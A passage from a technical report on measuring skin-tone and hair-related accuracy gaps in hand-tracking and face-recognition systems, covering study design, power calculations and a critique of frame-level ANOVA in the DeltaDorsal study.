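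Hair can distort the skin-tone reading too. Van Der Mei, Blizzard and colleagues (2002), in *Misclassification due to body hair and seasonal variation on melanin density estimates*, estimated melanin from reflected light in 104 volunteers before and after shaving. Shaving made no difference on the upper inner arm, but it substantially lowered the estimates on men's buttocks. A colorimeter could likewise read a hairy forearm as too dark, and a tester might then attribute an effect of hair to skin tone.

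### Crossing hair with skin tone

The effect of hair probably depends on the skin beneath it, so a study needs people with sparse and dense hair at every skin tone. Four hair grades and the three Monk bands from the FDA's draft guidance make 12 combinations. EgoTouch's 15 participants covered five Fitzpatrick types, which would make 20 combinations with four hair grades. Eight participants were type III, and types IV and VI had one person each, so at least nine combinations were empty. The study could not have shown, for example, whether dense hair matters more on type II skin than on type VI.

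Some cells are hard to fill even if a tester invites many people. In the cancer study, more than half of the men had dense forearm hair and none of the women did. Body hair also tends to be sparser on people with darker skin, though individuals vary widely, so people with dense hair and the darkest skin will be the hardest to find. Age is another complication, because grey hair stands out less on light skin and more on dark skin.

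If every densely haired participant is a man, hair density also varies with hand size, which Meta lists among the traits that can affect hand tracking. One solution is to compare hair levels among men only and test women separately for other gaps. Merging the hair grades into two levels, nil-to-sparse and moderate-to-dense, cuts the 12 cells to six. The light-skin group still needs both dark-haired and fair-haired people, because their hair differs so much in contrast with the skin.

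### Filming the same arm before and after shaving

To isolate the effect of hair, a tester can film a person touching their forearm, then film the same touches after shaving the forearm. Skin tone, hand size and touching style stay nearly the same, so a consistent change in accuracy is probably due to the hair.

The gain in precision is large. Suppose accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which is the spread that Mollyn and Harrison reported, and the effect of shaving varies between people by 1.5 points, which is an assumption. With 15 people filmed twice, the standard error of the average effect is 1.5 / √15, or about 0.4 points. With 15 different people split into a hairy group of seven and a hairless group of eight, it is

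3.5 × √(1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 1.8 points.

An effect has to be roughly twice its standard error to be distinguished from chance, so the paired test could detect a difference of about 0.8 percentage points and the split test one of about 3.6. If accuracy were 95% without hair, hair could raise the error rate from 5% to 8% and the split test might still miss it. The split test would need more than 300 people to match the paired test's precision.

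The shaved recording always comes second, so practice, tiredness or a change in daylight could look like an effect of shaving. To check for this, a tester can choose one of two neighbouring stretches of the outer forearm by coin toss and shave only that one. Any change on the unshaved stretch must come from something other than shaving. Each stretch should be well over 4 cm long so EgoTouch's crop fits inside it.

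Shaving can also redden the skin, so it helps to wait an hour or two before recording again. Shaving a few people who have almost no arm hair helps too, since any change in their results comes from the razor and not the hair. The same trained network should process the recordings from before and after shaving, and neither should appear in its training data. A system like DeltaDorsal, which compares the moving hand with a picture of it at rest, also needs a new resting picture after the shave.

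### Scalp hair in face recognition

Face researchers have studied hair much more than hand-tracking researchers have, mostly by sorting existing photographs. A face matcher makes a false match when photographs of two different people score above its threshold, and a false non-match when two photographs of the same person score below it. Both errors are often more common for women than for men, and one suspected cause is long hair covering part of the face.

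Early results conflicted on whether hair covering the face contributes to the gender gap in face recognition accuracy. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) removed photographs in which hair or a hat partly covered the forehead, and the gap remained. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) equalised how much of the face was visible, which reduced the gap in false non-matches. The results may differ because hair can cover more of the face than the forehead.

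In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) matched women and men by scalp hair, using a large collection of mugshot-style photographs. They excluded bald and bearded men, then paired each woman's photograph with the man's photograph in which scalp hair covered the most similar area. They kept only pairs whose hair areas overlapped by at least 80%. This left 2,127 photographs each of African-American men and women, and 684 each of Caucasian men and women.

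D-prime measures the gap as the distance between the averages of two sets of scores, divided by their typical spread. Among African-Americans, the gap between men's and women's scores for pairs of different people fell from 0.51 to 0.13. Among Caucasians, it fell only from 0.25 to 0.19. For pairs of the same person, the gap fell almost to zero in both groups.

To check whether the smaller sample could explain this, the team drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size. For African-Americans, the gap between different-person scores averaged 0.50 in these subsets, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so chance cannot plausibly explain a drop to 0.13. The Caucasian drop was within two standard deviations of the random average. The same-person results are weak because few people had more than one photograph left after the matching. D-prime compares whole sets of scores, but false matches come from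 the few highest ones, so a 75% fall in d-prime need not mean a 75% fall in the false match gap.

In a check on 100 clean-shaven men from each group, the sorting software recognised 81 of the Caucasian men as clean-shaven but only 32 of the African-American men. Bhatta and colleagues suggest that shadow or variation in pigment can look like stubble. Anyone who uses software to grade arm hair should run the same check at each skin tone.

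Hair affects human judgement too. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), volunteers sorting photographs sometimes rejected real pictures of a suspect because the hairstyle had changed. The observation was informal, but it suggests that human review of a matcher's results may not remove errors due to hair.

### Beards and moustaches

In *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias*, Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues (2023) trained a program to mark beard pixels and used it to sort pairs of photographs by beard size. A large beard covers at least 10% of the picture and a very large one at least 15%. The researchers set one threshold for each racial group, aiming for one false match per 10,000 comparisons, and counted false matches among people whose photographs were not used to set the thresholds.

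| Photographs of two different men | False matches per 10,000, African-American | False matches per 10,000, Caucasian |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean-shaven | 2.55 | 1.28 |
| One clean-shaven, one with a large beard | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Both with very large beards | 3.61 | 10.01 |

The matcher gives two strangers a higher similarity score when both have big beards and a lower one when only one has a beard. For the same reason, a man who grows a beard is harder to match with his old photograph. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of pair reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest false match rates from 10.8 to 1.8 for African-American men and from 25.9 to 1.3 for Caucasian men. The 1.8 excludes two of the five trials, in which at least one kind of pair had no false matches.

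The closest equivalent to the shaving test uses photographs of the same men with and without beards. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, found 5,000 such men in a web collection. They trained matchers on these men, changing only the share of bearded pictures each time. An equal mix of bearded and clean-shaven pictures still left a gap in d-prime, which measures how well a matcher separates same-person pairs from different-person pairs (higher is better). Caucasian men scored higher than African-American men when both photographs were clean-shaven (5.34 against 5.18), and lower when both showed facial hair (5.65 against 6.00). A tester could therefore reverse which group appears to do better by changing the proportion of beards in the test set.

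Some beard styles are too rare to test with real photographs. In *Facial Hair Area in Face Recognition Across Demographics*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) could confidently identify only nine photographs, out of 13,311 of Asian men, that showed a full side-to-side beard without a moustache. They therefore drew facial hair onto photographs of clean-shaven African-American and Caucasian men, filling the same areas with black, white, the man's average skin colour, his scalp-hair colour or pixels from a real beard. A moustache raised the measured similarity between different men more than a chin beard did, although the chin beard covered more than twice the area. The effect of position grew with the difference in brightness between the drawn hair and the skin, and the pattern did not hold when the fill matched the skin.

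A similar method could fill the empty cells in an arm-hair study. A tester could draw hairs of known colour, length and density onto recordings of hairless arms at every skin tone, then rerun the touch network. Drawn hairs would not bend under a fingertip or cast real shadows, so the tester would first need to check the method on arms recorded before and after shaving. This would mean drawing the missing hair back onto the second recording and comparing the network's errors with those on the first.

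## Choosing participants, conditions and sample size

Even with good records of skin and hair, a study needs enough participants to compare. EgoTouch had one participant with type VI skin, so any unusual result from that arm could have been specific to that person. To avoid this, a tester has to decide several things before recruiting, starting with how large a gap would matter to users.

### The smallest gap worth finding

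The easiest way to set this number is to work out how the errors affect users. EgoTouch missed 3.6% of touches, so a person typing a 40-tap message would lose one or two taps. At a 6.6% miss rate, they would lose two or three. A team might accept that 3-point gap for a typing aid but reject it for a button that confirms a payment.

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) suggests using the gap in the existing system as the tolerated gap. For a headset, that could be the gap on the previous hand tracker. The FDA's draft guidance on oximeters instead sets fixed limits. According to Medical Brief, average error should differ between light and dark skin by less than 3.5 points when blood oxygen is between 70% and 85%, and by less than 1.5 points when it is above 85%.

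These limits apply to the difference between groups, which an overall error figure can hide. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a study of devices the English health service gave to Covid patients, found that the ISO standard's single accuracy measure barely changed with differences by skin tone that could matter clinically.

### Whom to recruit

The FDA's three Monk bands would suit most camera tests, and filling them takes half as many people as filling all six Fitzpatrick types. The tester should keep recruiting until every band is full, because volunteers rarely include enough people with dark skin.

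The bands should also be similar in age, gender, hand size and hair. Testing light-skinned volunteers in one office and dark-skinned volunteers in another would make any difference between the rooms a confound. Extra volunteers help with all of this. *Contactless and Calibration-Free Blood Pressure and Pulse Rate Monitor*, which tested a camera system, allowed for up to 200 volunteers to get usable data from 85.

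### What 70 images per group can show

Google's October 2021 model card for MediaPipe hand tracking shows why the number of people matters. A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model and reports how well it works, often for different groups. Google tested a lite and a full version of its landmark model on 420 images, 70 for each Fitzpatrick type, split evenly by perceived gender. The full model's average errors were:

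| Fitzpatrick type | Error, % of palm size |
|---|---|
| I | 5.76 |
| II | 4.67 |
| III | 4.60 |
| IV | 4.69 |
| V | 4.53 |
| VI | 6.21 |

Errors are highest at the two ends of the skin tone scale in both the model and its lite version, although the card reports no pattern of error by skin tone. The two results are not independent evidence, because an image that is hard for one version is probably hard for the other.

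The largest difference is between types VI and V, at 1.68 points, or about 1.3 mm on an 80 mm palm. Its standard error is near 1.2, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 4.0 points. The data are therefore consistent with no gap, but also with a gap nearly as large as type V's error.

Chance alone also creates a gap between the best and worst of several groups, as in the earlier example of 120 people. If all six types had the same true error, that gap would still average about 2.1 points here, more than the 1.68 that Google found. It is fairer to pool types I and VI and compare them with the four in the middle. The difference is then 1.36 points with a standard error of about 0.73, which just misses the usual cutoff for statistical significance. Even this overstates the evidence, because the idea of pooling the two ends came from looking at the results.

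"No pattern" is a reasonable description of the card's numbers, but those numbers are weak evidence that the tracker works equally well on all skin.

### Statistical power

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a gap that really exists. Testers usually aim for 80%, and they usually accept a 5% chance of declaring a gap when there is none. For two groups of equal size, the number of independent cases needed in each is

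n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

where Δ is the gap the tester wants to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the errors within a group.

The formula follows from the standard error of the difference between the groups, σ√(2/n). An estimated gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A fifth of estimates fall more than 0.84 standard errors below the true gap. For four in five estimates to be significant, the true gap Δ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving Δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) for n gives the formula.

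On Google's card, a standard error of 1.2 with 70 images per group implies that σ is about 7.1 points. Detecting a gap of 1.68 points then takes

2 × 7.1² × 2.8² / 1.68² ≈ 280 images per group.

With 70 images, the power is only about 29%, so a test like Google's would miss a real gap of that size about seven times in ten. Because n depends on the square of Δ, small gaps quickly become expensive to detect:

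| Gap to detect | Images needed per group |
|---|---|
| 4 points | 50 |
| 3 points | 88 |
| 2 points | 198 |
| 1 point | 790 |

Singh and colleagues suggest taking σ from earlier audits, the model's training data or a small pilot study. They treat the result as a rough approximation, which is sensible given how uncertain σ usually is.

Their version of the formula allows for groups of different sizes. Suppose a system fails for 5% of lighter-skinned people and 10% of darker-skinned people, and the tester wants 80% power to detect the difference:

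| Share of sample with darker skin | Total people needed | Darker-skinned people among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 860 | 430 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 300 |
| 2% | 14,300 | 290 |

The last row is realistic, since Cabanas and colleagues found that only about 2% of the faces in their image set had dark skin. Adding thousands of lighter-skinned people hardly reduces the number of darker-skinned people the test needs. The most efficient split puts more people in the group whose results vary more, here about 58% in the darker-skinned group, but this saves only about 20 people compared with equal groups.

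### Very small groups

Some groups are so small that even the most extreme result can't give clear evidence of bias. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size, how lopsided the results must be to count as evidence. Suppose a face log-in fails for a quarter of all users, and a tester tries it on two people with very dark skin. Even if it fails for both, that would happen by chance one time in 16, or about 6%, which misses the usual 5% cutoff.

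Success in a small group is equally weak evidence. If the log-in works for both people, its true failure rate on very dark skin could still be as high as 78%, because at that rate two successes in a row would happen 5% of the time. Ten successes out of ten would lower that limit only to 26%.

The FDA's 2013 recommendations for oximeters set a minimum of two people with dark skin. The 2025 draft of the ISO oximeter standard set a minimum of 24 participants, including six from the three darkest Monk steps and six from the lightest, according to *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*. The blood-pressure camera study took its total of 85 participants from a blood-pressure standard, a figure that dates back to a 1987 committee. No standard for such cameras specified a mix of skin tones, so the team added a requirement that at least 20% of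 participants, or 17 people, have type V or VI skin.

To compare these plans, suppose each one tested a touch system instead, and accuracy varied between people by 3.5 points, as it did for EgoTouch:

| Plan | People in the two groups | Gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Draft ISO standard, 2025 | 6 and 6 | 5.7 points |
| Blood-pressure camera study | 17 and 68 | 2.7 points |
| FDA draft, 2025 | 38 and 38 | 2.2 points |

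The first figure is too low, because the formula underestimates the sample size needed when groups are tiny. Detecting a 2-point gap would take about 48 people per group, or 144 across three bands, close to the 150 that the FDA recommends.

### Showing that a gap is small

A company usually wants to show that its system has no important gap, and failing to find one isn't enough. For this purpose, Singh and colleagues recommend a test that starts by assuming an unacceptable gap and requires the data to rule it out. On Google's card, the interval for types VI and V reaches 4.0 points, so a gap of 2 points can't be ruled out. If there were truly no gap, a test with about 200 images per group would put the upper end of the interval below 2 points four times in five.

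The FDA takes a similar approach in its draft, which asks manufacturers for data on whether performance is "non-disparate" across skin pigmentation. It also plans to publish a list of oximeters that have demonstrated this. A small, noisy study then makes it harder for a manufacturer to show non-disparate performance, whereas in an ordinary test for a gap it helps the manufacturer by making a real gap harder to detect.

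### Repeated images are not new people

The 280 images per group in the calculation above have to be independent, which in practice means 280 different people. Photographs of the same hand share its size, creases, hair and skin tone, so the second one adds less information than the first. The usual correction is

effective number = N × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of people, k is the number of images of each, and ρ is the share of the variation in error that comes from differences between people. Suppose ρ is 0.5. Then 14 people photographed 20 times each provide 280 images, but these are worth only about 27 independent ones. To match 280 independent images, a tester would need:

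| Images per person | People needed | Total images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 280 |
| 5 | 168 | 840 |
| 20 | 147 | 2,940 |

Taking five images per person instead of one reduces the number of people needed by 112, while taking 20 instead of five reduces it by only 21 more. No number of images would bring the total below 140 people. Similarly, if any of the 70 images per type in Google's card show the same person, the true standard error is larger than 1.2. The FDA's draft counts people and readings separately, recommending 20 to 24 paired readings from each participant. Treating video frames as independent cases also understates the standard error, on a much larger scale, as the next section discusses.

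Google does not seem to have replaced the card. Its developer guide, *Hand Landmarker*, still linked to the October 2021 version in January 2025. The late-2026 edition describes the same full model, with the same input sizes and roughly 30,000 real training images. The 420 images are therefore probably still Google's main public evidence on how this tracker performs across skin tones.

### Lighting and poses

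Lighting has to be crossed with skin tone, meaning that people in every skin-tone band are recorded under every light. Otherwise the test can miss a gap or even reverse it. Here are invented miss rates for a hand tracker:

| | Bright room | Dim room |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 4% | 6% |
| Darker skin | 4% | 16% |

Testing only in the bright room would reveal no gap. If the lighter-skinned volunteers came on dim evenings and the darker-skinned volunteers on bright mornings, the tracker would even seem to work better on darker skin, at 4% against 6%. Only the full table shows the 10-point gap in dim light. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one factor depends on the other.

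*True to Tone?* (2026) found a large interaction between lighting and skin tone when it compared skin tones in photographs with those of virtual humans made from them. It measured the error in degrees of ITA under three lighting set-ups. For the two lightest skin categories, the error hardly changed with the lighting. For the second-darkest, the median error rose from 4° under the best set-up to 40° under the worst, and for the darkest it rose from 11° to 54°. These are errors in the colour of a rendered face, so they don't show that a hand tracker would fail in the same way, but they suggest that testing under a single lighting set-up can be misleading.

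Existing image collections rarely help researchers study the effect of the overall level of light. Wu and colleagues noted in 2022 that the earlier face datasets they reviewed did not allow this.

Recording every participant under every light is the best design, because each person can then be compared with themselves, as in the shaving test. A bright office, a dim living room and a window behind the hand would cover much of ordinary use. The tester should measure the light level at the skin, leave the camera on the automatic exposure that customers will use, and vary the order of the conditions so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same one.

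Three lighting conditions, two backgrounds (one pale and one dark) and six poses make 36 combinations, which take only six minutes per person to record at ten seconds each. The poses should include hard ones, such as a fist or a hand seen edge-on, where the tracker has fewer visual cues and faint creases might matter more. If the team has to cut something, it should drop poses before lighting conditions, because there is a clearer reason to expect lighting to affect skin tones differently.

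### A ground truth that works on all skin

Ground truth, the set of answers that the tester treats as correct, may be less accurate on dark skin, as with the redness labels. The test can then show a gap that the system doesn't have. Suppose a tracker's typical error is 8 mm for everyone, and annotators place the reference points with a typical error of 2 mm on light hands and 5 mm on dark ones. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the measured error is 8.2 mm on light hands and 9.4 mm on dark ones. That false gap of 1.2 mm is almost as large as the difference between types V and VI on Google's card.

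Using another vision system as the reference is riskier still. For *Hi5*, Hasan, Ozel and colleagues (2024) trained one hand model on computer-generated images with balanced skin tones and another on 10,000 real photographs. The photographs they used to compare the models across four skin-tone categories had no landmark labels, so they treated MediaPipe's output as correct. The model trained on real photographs had an average error of 29.4 pixels on dark hands and 21.8 on very fair ones, while the model trained on computer-generated images had 25.8 and 23.3.

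This could mean that balanced training images narrow the gap, but the scores only measure agreement with MediaPipe. If MediaPipe misplaces points on dark hands, a model that placed them correctly would score lower.

Another comparison in the same study depended heavily on the reference labels. On real photographs labelled by people, the model trained on real images had an error of 37.7 pixels, against 68.1 for the model trained on synthetic images. When Hasan and colleagues switched to MediaPipe's labels, the errors were nearly equal, at 54.6 and 52.6 pixels. Part of the reason is that the human annotators marked points on the surface of the hand, while the points in the synthetic images were inside the joints.

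MediaPipe also failed to find a hand in 300 of the 1,703 photographs, and the team dropped those from the second comparison. Dropping such failures can completely hide a gap. If a tracker finds all 100 light-skinned hands but only 80 of 100 dark-skinned ones, and places the points equally well on the hands it finds, the average landmark error will be the same for both groups. Testers should report missed hands separately and never remove them just because the reference system missed them too.

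Medical instruments can also be poor references. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* tested popular devices on 34 people and found that nine of the 11 did worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest. Researchers who check a camera's blood oxygen estimates against a fingertip oximeter could therefore mistake the oximeter's errors for the camera's. Blood samples avoid this problem but are more invasive.

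For touch, the reference can be a thin pressure sensor or an electrical contact that doesn't cover the skin in view. For landmarks, several cameras around the hand give annotators more angles to work from. With either method, two annotators should independently label the same sample of images. The tester should check whether their disagreement varies by skin tone before trusting any gap smaller than that disagreement.

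### Keeping the tested person out of the training data

A neural network can learn the particular creases, moles and hairs of the people it trains on. If frames of the same person's arm appear in both the training and test data, the network will score better on that person than it would on a new customer.

Putting frames from the same people in both the training and test sets can also hide a gap. Suppose a network scores 96% on everyone whose arm it has trained on. On new people, it scores 95% for type III skin, which was common among its training participants, but 85% for type VI skin. If the test used only people the network had trained on, both groups would score 96%.

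Small studies usually use leave-one-person-out testing, which trains the network on everyone but one participant, tests it on that person, and repeats until everyone has been tested. The threshold also has to be chosen without the tested person's frames, because using them leaks information into the test. If a study has only one participant of type VI, the network tested on that person has trained on nobody of that type. A poor score may then reflect the missing training data, and a final product trained on everyone might do somewhat better. Recruiting several people in every band keeps some of them in the training data each time.

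A model can still have an advantage when it is tested on people who were not in its training data. Hasan and colleagues point out that a model is naturally favored when its training and test images come from the same collection, with the same annotators. The same is probably true when both sets are recorded in the same room or with the same camera or headset. A team with the resources should record a final test group somewhere else, include every skin-tone band, and keep those recordings from the developers until the system is finished.

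## Comparing hand-sensing errors with standard tests

The PressureVision and DeltaDorsal papers each used standard statistical tests to compare a hand-sensing system's errors across skin tones. Both reported no meaningful difference, but neither study had enough participants to establish that. DeltaDorsal's shortage of participants is easy to miss because its test ran on 172,222 video frames.

### P-values, analysis of variance and effect size

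A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the measured one if the groups really had the same error. On Google's model card, errors for skin types V and VI differed by 1.68 points, with a standard error of about 1.2. That difference is 1.4 standard errors, and one at least that large would occur by chance about 16% of the time (p = 0.16). Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

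A p-value depends on both the size of the gap and the amount of data, so it does not measure the size of the gap. It is also not the probability that the gap is zero. If Google had found the same 1.68-point gap with 700 independent images per type instead of 70, p would have been about 0.00001, but the gap would be equally important to users.

Testing every pair of groups also creates false alarms. Six skin types make 15 pairs, and if all six had the same true error, at least one pair would look significant about one time in three. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) avoids this by testing all the groups at once. It splits the variation in the errors into a part between the group averages and a part within the groups, then calculates

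F = [η² / (k − 1)] / [(1 − η²) / (n − k)]

where k is the number of groups, n is the number of cases and η² (eta squared) is the share of all the variation that lies between the groups. If the groups don't really differ, F is usually close to 1. A much larger F gives a small p-value.

η² is a measure of effect size, meaning how big a difference is regardless of how sure anyone can be of it. It runs from 0 to 1, but it is a poor guide to how much a gap matters. For the invented face detector, with its miss rates of 1% and 20%, η² is 0.115. If only 20 of the 1,000 people had darker skin instead of 100, η² would fall to 0.05 with exactly the same miss rates. A gap in points, degrees or millimetres doesn't shrink just because the study recruited fewer of the people it affects.

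### PressureVision and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

In *Pressure Vision*, Grady, Tang and colleagues (2022) estimated how hard a hand presses on a flat surface from a single colour image. When a finger presses down, the fingertip loses colour, its pad widens and the last joint bends backwards. A contractor filmed 36 people pressing, pinching and drawing on a pressure sensor, and a neural network learned to turn each picture into a map of pressure. The sensor's readings served as the correct answers, so nobody had to judge contact from pictures of the skin.

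The team scored the network by treating each pressure map as a landscape whose height represents pressure. The score is the volume that the true and estimated landscapes share, divided by the volume that at least one of them fills. Suppose the pad measures 10 units of pressure at each of two points, and the network estimates 10 at one, 5 at the other and 5 at a third point that nobody touched. The shared volume is 15 and the combined volume is 25, so the score is 60%. The network could choose among only nine levels of pressure, which capped its score at 81%.

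Grady and colleagues worried that darker skin would lower performance, so they recruited people with a wide range of skin tones, measured each person's skin with a colorimeter and sorted them into three categories. The six people set aside for the main test were too few to compare skin tones, so the researchers used five-fold cross-validation on the other 30. They trained the network on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every fifth. The scores were 38.5% for light skin, 37.2% for medium and 39.0% for dark.

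They then ran a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each pair of categories and found no significant difference. This test compares whole sets of scores, not only their averages. For each group, it plots a curve, rising from 0 to 1, of the share of cases that score below each possible value. The test statistic, D, is the largest vertical distance between the two curves. If 60% of light-skinned cases and 45% of dark-skinned cases score below 38%, the distance at that point is 0.15. The test can therefore detect a difference between groups with similar averages if one group's worst scores are much worse.

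With few people, however, only a very large difference counts as significant. Grady and colleagues do not give the size of each category, but if their 30 people were split into three equal groups of ten, the curves for two groups would have to be 0.7 apart. For example, if nine of the ten people in one group scored below some value, at most two of the ten in the other could. For bell-shaped scores, that distance corresponds to averages about two standard deviations apart. Assuming a standard deviation of 5 points between people, the gap would be about 10 points on a score of 38%. The test would usually miss a real gap of 4 or 5 points.

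The paper doesn't state what the test counted as one case, but it was probably not a single image. The six people in the main test supplied about 490,000 images, so 30 people would supply around 2.4 million. With that many cases, a gap of only 0.002 between curves would be significant, and score differences of up to 1.8 points would almost certainly have been significant too. The cases were more likely people or recordings. That is the better choice, but it leaves the test with little power to detect differences.

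The team also changed the lights between participants but not during each person's session, so differences in lighting were mixed up with differences between people. If the dark-skinned participants happened to get more favourable lights, that could have hidden a gap. The scores are still mildly reassuring because they were highest for dark skin. They rule out a severe failure on dark skin under bright studio lights, but not a moderate gap.

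### DeltaDorsal and 172,222 frames

To test DeltaDorsal, which reads finger positions from the back of the hand, Huang and colleagues filmed 12 people making 17 gestures in three hand positions and used motion capture to measure the correct joint angles. In leave-one-person-out testing, the average error was 6.41°, with a standard deviation of 0.92° across participants' averages.

Huang and colleagues then ran an ANOVA on the errors, grouped by skin tone, and got p = 4.07 × 10⁻²⁰⁵ and η² = 0.0055. They interpreted this as a real but tiny effect and concluded that skin tone "does not meaningfully affect hand pose prediction accuracy". Elsewhere in the paper, they call the system "skin-tone agnostic".

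The two numbers show what the test counted. The 12 participants fell on five steps of the Monk scale, so k is 5. Taking n as the number of frames,

0.0055 × 172,222 / 0.9945 ≈ 950,

and dividing by k − 1 = 4 gives an F of about 238. The corresponding p-value is close to 10⁻²⁰⁴, which agrees with the published figure once the rounding of η² is allowed for. The ANOVA therefore treated every frame as an independent case, as if 172,222 people had each held up a hand once.

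The unit of analysis (what counts as one independent case) should have been the person, because each participant contributed about 14,000 frames of the same hand. If errors on single frames have a standard deviation of 4.4°, the formula for repeated images in the previous section makes the 172,222 frames equivalent to only about 270 independent ones. Huang and colleagues report about that standard deviation for frames where at most half of the fingers' surface was visible.

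A frame-by-frame ANOVA would show a significant effect of almost anything that differs between people. Two participants with identical skin tone would typically differ by about 1.3° in average error because their hands differ. With 14,000 frames each, the calculated standard error of that difference would be about 0.05°, so the gap would appear to be about 25 standard errors wide. Sorting the 12 participants into five groups by birthday would almost certainly have given a tiny p-value too.

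### Why the small effect size doesn't settle it

The small η² doesn't protect against this, even though it barely depends on the number of frames. Its denominator is all the variation between frames, and most of that comes from what the hand is doing. DeltaDorsal's average error was 9.94° on fists and 5.43° on taps. Skin tone is fixed for each person, so it can explain only differences between people, which make up 0.92² / 4.4², or about 4.4%, of the total with the assumed 4.4° spread. Even if skin tone explained every difference between the 12 participants, η² would be only about 0.044, which would still look negligible.

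An η² of 0.0055 can also correspond to a gap large enough to matter. For two groups of equal size, the gap is 2 × 4.4° × √0.0055, or about 0.65°, a tenth of the average error. For comparison, DeltaDorsal's overall error was only 0.33° lower than that of HaMeR, the larger model that Huang and colleagues used as their main comparison.

Compared with the differences between people, skin tone explains about an eighth (0.0055 / 0.044). That is less than chance would be expected to produce. Sorting 12 people into five groups at random explains 4/11 of the differences between them on average, or 36%. Running the ANOVA on 12 personal averages with an η² of one-eighth gives

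F = (0.125 / 4) / (0.875 / 7) = 0.25

and a p-value of about 0.9. On these assumptions, the "highly significant" effect of skin tone disappears entirely.

That does not make the system equally accurate on all skin, because 12 people can't show it. Five participants were at Monk steps 2 to 4 and seven at steps 5 to 7. The standard error of the difference between two such groups is

0.92 × √(1/5 + 1/7) ≈ 0.54°.

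With so few people, a 95% interval extends 2.23 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.96. Even if the two groups had identical averages, the interval would run from −1.2° to 1.2°. The study therefore can't rule out a gap of up to 1.2°, which is more than three times DeltaDorsal's lead over HaMeR.

Only one person was at step 2, so the "effect" of that step only reflects how well the system worked on her hand. Skin tone also overlapped with gender, since all three people at steps 2 and 3 were women and all three at step 7 were men. Participants rated the hair on their hands from 1 to 5. Eight chose 1, and the four who gave higher ratings were all men at step 5 or 7. Huang and colleagues published the ratings but did not test them, and in this sample the effect of hair can't be separated from that of gender or skin tone. They call for a larger study with a wider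 range of skin, hair and lighting.

### Averaging within each person

The simplest fix is to reduce each person's frames to one error value before running any test. DeltaDorsal would then have 12 errors instead of 172,222, and an ordinary comparison of groups would treat the sample as 12 people.

People's average errors can differ just because their recordings contain different mixes of gestures. Suppose the true error is 10° on fists and 5.4° on taps for everyone. Someone with as many fist frames as tap frames averages 7.7°, while someone whose recording is one-fifth fists averages 6.3°. The 1.4° difference comes entirely from the mix. The mix can easily become uneven when researchers delete bad frames, as Huang and colleagues did where the motion capture had failed. Averaging within each gesture first, then across gestures with equal weights, prevents the mix from affecting the comparison.

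Testers should average errors separately for lighting conditions that might affect skin tones differently. For each person, they can subtract the bright-room error from the dim-room error, then compare those differences between groups. For the invented hand tracker from the previous section, this comparison would show the 10-point gap directly.

### A random effect for each person

A tester who wants to keep every frame can fit a model that knows which frames belong to whom:

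error = baseline + b × skin tone + person + remainder

The baseline and b are the same for everyone, and b is how much the error changes with each step of skin tone. The "person" term is a random effect that shifts each participant's error up or down. These shifts are assumed to follow a bell curve whose width is estimated from the data. The remainder is the variation from frame to frame.

The model then judges b against the spread between people, as it should. For a comparison of two groups of n₁ and n₂ people with m frames each, the squared standard error of the gap is

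(σₚ² + σᵣ² / m) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where σₚ is the spread between people and σᵣ the spread of the remainder. In DeltaDorsal, σₚ² is about 0.85 and σᵣ² / m is about 0.001. More footage of the same people would therefore barely reduce the standard error.

When every person has the same number of frames in every condition, this model and the simple averages give the same gap and almost the same interval. The model is more useful when frame counts are uneven, or when the tester wants to include pose, lighting, hair and skin tone together. It needs a second random effect, for the recording, because video at 30 frames a second contains long runs of nearly identical pictures. If each person appears under several lights, the model should let the effect of light vary from person to person, or its interval for that effect will be too narrow.

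A small sample remains a problem because twelve people give only a rough estimate of how much people vary. Some software treats that estimate as exact by default, which makes the p-values too small. A tester with fewer than about 30 people should use a small-sample correction, such as Satterthwaite's or Kenward and Roger's, and check the result against the simple averages. If the two disagree badly, something is wrong with the model.

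### Reporting the gap and testing for equivalence

Whichever method the tester uses, the main result should be the gap in the units measured, with an interval, such as "0.3° worse on darker skin, 95% interval −0.9° to 1.5°". This shows that the data are consistent with a gap as large as 1.5°. A reader couldn't tell that from "p = 0.6" or "η² = 0.01".

To claim that skin tone doesn't matter, a team needs an equivalence test, which Singh and colleagues recommend for showing that a gap is small. The test's margin is the largest acceptable gap. One degree at the knuckle moves the tip of an 80 mm finger by about 1.4 mm, so a team might decide that a gap of up to 1° either way is harmless. Two one-sided tests, one for each direction, then check whether the data rule out a gap of 1° or more. If both p-values are below 0.05, the team can call the groups equivalent within that margin. Checking whether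 a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −1° and 1° gives the same result. The interval is 90% because each end has its own 5% test.

Here are four invented results with a margin of 1°:

| Measured gap | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | −0.2° to 0.4° | No significant gap | Equivalent |
| 0.5° | 0.2° to 0.8° | Significant gap | Equivalent |
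| 0.5° | −0.5° to 1.5° | No significant gap | Not shown |
| 1.6° | 1.2° to 2.0° | Significant gap | Not shown |

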